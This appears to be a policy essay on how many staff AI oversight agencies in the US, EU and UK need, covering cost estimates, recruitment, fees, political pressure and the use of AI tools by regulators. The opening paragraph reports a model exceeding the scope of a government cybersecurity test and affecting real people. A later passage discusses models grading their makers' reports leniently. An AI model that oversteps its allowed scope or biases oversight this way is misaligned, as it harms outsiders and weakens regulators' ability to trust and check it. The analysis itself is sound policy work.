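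Britain's AI Security Institute found a different incident without a report from the developer, because it was running the test itself. In nine of 43 runs of the cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its report on 4 August, and Anthropic's own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), followed in October. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so government testing can cause incidents as well as reveal them.

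### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company later called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

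The researchers dispute OpenAI's account in a letter to its safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said the reason OpenAI gave was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts.

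OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three shared, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Even a safety researcher can disclose legitimate company secrets, but a company could also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of people whose findings it disliked. An agency could judge if it had the power to demand the company's messages and investigation file.

The researchers say they fear the dismissals have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct. Other employees know that three people lost their jobs in a dispute involving an outside evaluator, but they don't know exactly what was allowed, so the safest response is to tell evaluators less.

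California's new protections may not have helped, because they cover disclosures to government authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. A state that wants private evaluators to do part of its checking could extend the same protection to employees who answer the evaluators' questions. It could also have the company and the evaluator agree in writing, before the work starts, on what staff may share.

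### When companies have a reason to confess

Aviation officials get people to report their own mistakes by reducing the penalty. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the US Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty. It can still punish crimes and deliberate violations.

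A discount for self-reporting is harder to design when an AI company expects its breach to stay secret. Suppose a developer faces a $2 billion fine but would pay only a quarter of it, $500 million, if it disclosed the breach itself. If the agency has a 10 percent chance of discovering and punishing the breach on its own, the expected fine for staying silent is $200 million. The developer will disclose only if the agency reduces the fine by more than 90 percent or raises the chance of punishment above 25 percent, for example through inspection.

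Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found something similar in a 2008 study of an American programme that reduces penalties for companies that report their own environmental violations. Factories and other sites were more likely to report themselves if the authorities had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. The inspections may have drawn managers' attention to problems they had overlooked, but even then the agency would have received fewer reports if it had stopped inspecting.

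## How many staff are enough, and what would more staff not fix?

Inspections, repeated tests and follow-up on tips all need staff. Proposals for the American and European agencies range from less than double their present resources to almost seven times as much, partly because the proposals cover different jobs.

### What the published estimates count

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made the most detailed estimate. It listed the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI in July 2025, talked to people at AI testing organisations, and worked out what each task would cost. Doing everything would cost $84 million a year. A minimal version, with basic tests and little work with industry or other countries, would cost $26 million, which is still more than the roughly $15 million CAISI has.

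| Task | Yearly cost in the full version |
|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Following AI progress and running the tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million |
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Support staff, overhead, outside contracts and computing | About $32 million |

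IFP assumed that every employee earns $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and costs the center 1.8 times that. It then added 10 percent for other overhead and, on top of that, 10 percent for outside contracts and 8 percent for computing. On those assumptions, $84 million pays for about 184 people:

$84 million / ($195,200 × 1.8 × 1.10 × 1.18) ≈ 184

The minimal version would have about 57, nearly twice CAISI's present staff.

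Almost every item is a percentage of pay, so if salaries had to be 50 percent higher, the full version would cost about $126 million. The allowance for computing, less than $6 million, is also a judgement, and models that reason at length are expensive to test. If computing cost half as much as the staff, the total would be about $114 million. IFP also expects engineers to move from writing tests to running them, because a test can stay useful for many years. That seems optimistic, since new models often master a test within a year or two.

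Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, gives a similar figure but has published no calculation for it. At a hearing in July 2026 he said CAISI would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. His bill provides $20 million, less than IFP's minimal version. Obernolte had offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million, but withdrew it and said nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. Sources told Transformer that a House rule kept the bill under a $20 million ceiling. The $100 million also appears in a broader draft bill, under which CAISI would license and oversee private auditors, a job that is not on IFP's list.

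Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, reports that eight think tanks asked for the same number in an open letter. Starting from the 36 officials that item mentions, the AI Office would have to grow by 30 to 40 people a year, not counting replacements for people who resign. The Commission plans to recruit about that many for the whole Office in 2027.

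The highest European figure comes from an older piece, *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), which called for more than 200 people in two AI Office units by the end of 2025. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, supported the figure mainly with comparisons. The British institute had over 150 staff and no law to enforce, and the Commission had promised 200 people for its platform law. If he meant the two enforcement units, their 71 staff in July 2026 were about a third of what he wanted.

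Comparisons can justify almost any number. IFP calculates that if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does, CAISI would receive $850 million, ten times what IFP itself estimates CAISI needs.

A better way is to start from the work. For six frontier developers, the estimates in earlier sections add up like this:

| Task | Lean agency | Full agency |
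|---|---|---|
| Auditing developers | 21.5, with outside auditors doing most of the work | 47.5, with the agency doing it all |
| Permanent teams and their specialists | 18, for two officials per developer | 90, for ten per developer |
| Handling 1,000 tips a year | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| One large court case | 10 | 10 |
| Managers and support, one for every eight others | 7 | 19 |
| Total | 62 | 172 |

Some of this work overlaps, so both totals are probably a little high. The two agencies differ by 110 people, 72 of them in the permanent teams, so a dispute about headcount is largely about how closely officials should follow each company. The AI Office's 71 enforcement staff would be enough for the lean version if they had nothing else to do, but they also have to deal with copyright rules at more than 30 companies.

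### Why recruitment is slow

An agency with money for 172 people would still have to recruit them. The AI Office's salaries are good by academic standards, and its staff pay little tax, but the EU's rigid pay scales leave it little room to improve an offer. In 2025 Transformer reported that candidates were taking other jobs while they waited months for an answer. The Office also faces informal pressure to balance its staff among the EU's 27 nationalities. Many of the best European researchers have moved to the United States, or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

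Vacancies in senior posts can make other posts harder to fill. Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the Commission should look outside its own staff for a lead scientific adviser, because the Office would struggle to attract scientists without a well-qualified leader. Applications for the adviser post closed in December 2024. In September 2025 the Office still had neither an adviser nor a head of its safety unit, though the Commission may have filled both posts since.

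The British institute avoided several of these obstacles. The government freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy and started it with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's budget. It hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. Well-known researchers like them make it easier to recruit others. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. Researchers may also prefer the British jobs because they can study models instead of enforcing a law.

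In the United States, secrecy is becoming another obstacle. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026). Classified work requires a security clearance, which can take many months to get and is normally open only to American citizens. A large share of the AI researchers in the United States come from abroad.

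### Higher pay, borrowed staff and fees

Some American financial regulators, including the SEC and the FDIC, already pay above the ordinary federal scale. IFP suggests that CAISI use special pay categories for senior researchers. Doubling the salaries of 40 specialists would cost about $8 million a year, more than half of CAISI's current budget. Even then, a researcher who could earn $1 million a year at a developer would give up about $600,000.

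Higher pay would attract more people from the developers, and many of them would own shares in their old employer. American law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their investments, so they would have to sell the shares or avoid working on matters affecting the company they know best.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said at Obernolte's hearing that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". If a tour lasts two years and a newcomer takes six months to become useful, the agency loses a quarter of each tour. Short tours also make regulatory capture more likely, because officials will soon be looking for their next job.

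CAISI could borrow staff from universities or other agencies instead, but IFP thinks this would not be enough even for a minimal version of CAISI. The European Commission borrows experts from national governments, which keep paying their salaries. This creates a different conflict of interest, since a French official might have to judge Mistral, France's leading developer.

Compulsory fees could pay for permanent staff. Developers would probably want the agency to meet deadlines in return, as drug companies did. An agency funded equally by six developers would lose a sixth of its income if one left the market, unless the law made the others cover the gap. Congress or the EU could reduce this dependence by setting the agency's budget first and then dividing the bill among developers.

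The Commission already charges the largest online platforms up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income for supervising them. The AI Act created no similar fee. Copying the formula would be a mistake, because a fee based on profit raises nothing from a developer that is losing money.

IFP also supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation to accept money from companies and charities for projects such as fellowships. Public money would still pay for CAISI's core work. That division is sensible, because a developer could stop donating whenever it disliked CAISI's findings.

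### How far AI tools can replace staff

AI tools could save the most work by narrowing down what officials have to check. In the earlier sampling example, each developer made 1,000 claims, and each claim took officials two days to check. Checking every claim from six developers would take about 55 officials. If 60 of those 6,000 claims were false, and an AI tool flagged 90 percent of the false claims and 2 percent of the true ones, officials would have 173 flagged claims to check, which would take fewer than two people.

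The error rates are assumptions, and the tool could examine only the records that developers handed over. But the example shows why the possible savings are much larger than what an agency could achieve by hiring.

AI could also help with evaluations. IFP notes that evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly, and try many set-ups to find the limits of what it can do. A second model can do much of this work, just as Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts.

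A tool would save less time on tips. It could take over most of the sorting, which was two-fifths of the work in the earlier example, but people would still have to demand records and question employees. The Commission has reserved the right to interview developers' staff during investigations (Fortune, 2026).

Governments have had mixed results using AI for staff work. In early 2024, Australia's financial regulator tested whether a model could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Reviewers gave the staff's summaries 81 percent and the model's 47 percent. That model, Meta's Llama 2, is now several generations old, and current ones would do far better. In June 2025, the FDA gave its employees a tool called Elsa, built on Anthropic's Claude. CNN reported the next month that some employees had found made-up studies in its output.

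French government inspectors concluded in IGAS's *AI and the public administration* (2026) that specialised tools, such as those for detecting fraud, were the most promising, provided that departments developed them with their staff. The European Commission as a whole is moving slowly. Outside advisers have recommended that it run trials in two or three departments by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026). If the AI Office waited for those trials, it would go without such tools for more than its first year of enforcement.

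The best AI tools come from the companies the agencies oversee. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that language models grading texts tended to favour their own. A model might similarly grade its maker's safety reports too leniently, because the company designed it to or because it misses the same problems as the model that helped write them.

Suppose each of the six developers makes ten false claims, and the agency's tool catches nine from every company except the one that made the tool, from which it catches only one. That company would look like the most honest. Officials could detect this bias by planting false claims in copies of each company's reports and counting how many the tool found. They could also have two companies' models check the same documents. For confidential files, an agency could run a model with published weights on its own machines, so that no developer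 could see its questions or cut off its access.

### Known problems at Silicon Valley Bank

More officials or better software will not help if an agency finds a serious problem and does not act on it. For example, Silicon Valley Bank failed with 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors.

Silicon Valley Bank's assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion, and the Federal Reserve moved it to a larger supervisory team. In November 2021 officials reported weaknesses in its plans for a sudden loss of deposits. In May 2022 they criticised its board and risk management. That August they lowered its management grade and began preparing an agreement that would commit it to improvements. Seven months later they were still preparing the agreement and were also planning to lower the bank's grade for interest-rate risk, the main source of its losses. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew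 $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Fed's own review found that staffing had not kept up with the banks' growth. Between 2016 and 2022, the number of supervisors fell by 3 percent while banks' assets grew by 37 percent. But staff also told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. More examiners might have recognised the interest-rate problem sooner, or they might only have added to the 31 warnings.

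Congress tried to prevent this kind of delay in 1991 by requiring supervisors to step in when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Silicon Valley Bank's official capital stayed above those levels because the rules let it leave out losses on bonds it had not sold. An AI law could require an agency to act when a developer misses a deadline or a model reaches a set score on a test for dangerous capabilities. Such a law would have the same weakness, because lawmakers would have to choose the right measure in advance.

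EU governments have considered giving officials more discretion instead. An early draft of changes to the AI Act would have required the AI Office to open proceedings over certain AI systems whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, the next draft allowed the office to investigate but did not require it to. Discretion lets a small staff drop minor cases, but it also makes it easier to drop an important case against a powerful company.

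### Political pressure

CAISI cannot impose penalties, so publishing its findings is one of its few ways to influence a developer. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told the center to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

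Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. He pointed out that the center's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American companies avoid unsafe models. Officials may have good reasons to keep some results secret, such as instructions for exploiting a weakness, but CAISI could leave those out of a public summary.

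Chris Fall, the center's director, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026) noted in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that no reason had emerged, so his departure may have been unrelated to the reports. According to Transformer, the White House removed Fall's predecessor, Collin Burns, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His removal could discourage Anthropic researchers from joining CAISI.

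A hundred more testers would not have changed any of this. In August the White House also decided to show its framework for testing models only to a select group of companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Congress could give CAISI a legal duty to publish and its director a fixed term. The duty to publish would probably be more secure, because the Supreme Court has become less willing to let Congress limit the president's power to dismiss officials.

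More staff would let the AI Office prepare more cases, but the Commission would still decide whether to impose the fines. The Office is part of the Commission, whose leaders also have to think about trade and economic growth. The New York Times investigation that Uuk summarises found in September that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, and worried that doing so would hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. Voss, who belongs to the same party as von der Leyen, said enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he wanted.

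### Models change faster than cases finish

Even a willing agency has to show a company the evidence and give it time to answer. A developer that releases a major model every four months would release six in the two years the Commission took to fine X.

Extra staff can shorten only part of a case. Suppose a two-year case consists of a year of work by officials and a year of waiting for the company's replies and other formal steps. Doubling the staff would at best reduce the case to 18 months, and the company could then appeal. A temporary order can restrain a company while its case continues, but officials have to be ready to defend that order too. European competition law allows such orders, but the Commission's 2019 order against the chip company Broadcom was its first in 18 years.

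### The case against a larger agency

Opponents of larger agencies argue that more officials mainly ask more questions. Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's top supervisor in 2025, has argued that bank examiners spent too much time on procedures and paperwork and too little on serious financial risks. The supervision of Silicon Valley Bank gives her argument some support, because officials criticised the bank's governance at length before they dealt with its exposure to interest rates. A larger AI agency could similarly write many reports about a developer's safety procedures and still miss a dangerous model.

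European companies complain more broadly about the cost of regulation. ERT's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* cites estimates that compliance may cost around €500 billion a year, but that figure covers far more than AI, so it is little help in deciding how large the AI Office should be. The direct burden on frontier developers would probably be modest. If each of the full agency's 172 officials kept five employees busy, that would occupy 860 people, less than 3 percent of the staff at six developers with 5,000 employees each. The same demands would take up a larger share of a smaller company's staff.

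Delay could cost the leading developers much more. If they had to wait for approval, more testers could shorten the wait, as more reviewers did at the FDA. If they could release models without approval, a larger staff would mostly mean more requests to answer, and any benefit would have to come from officials finding problems and getting them fixed. The objection is therefore strongest against large permanent teams with no limits on what they can demand.

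Obernolte's uncertainty about what CAISI needs is a reason to expand it in stages. Congress could fund IFP's minimal version first and require the center to publish how long its tests take, how many problems they find and how many of those the developers fix. If the tests took longer and the developers fixed no more problems, the critics would have good evidence against the next funding increase.
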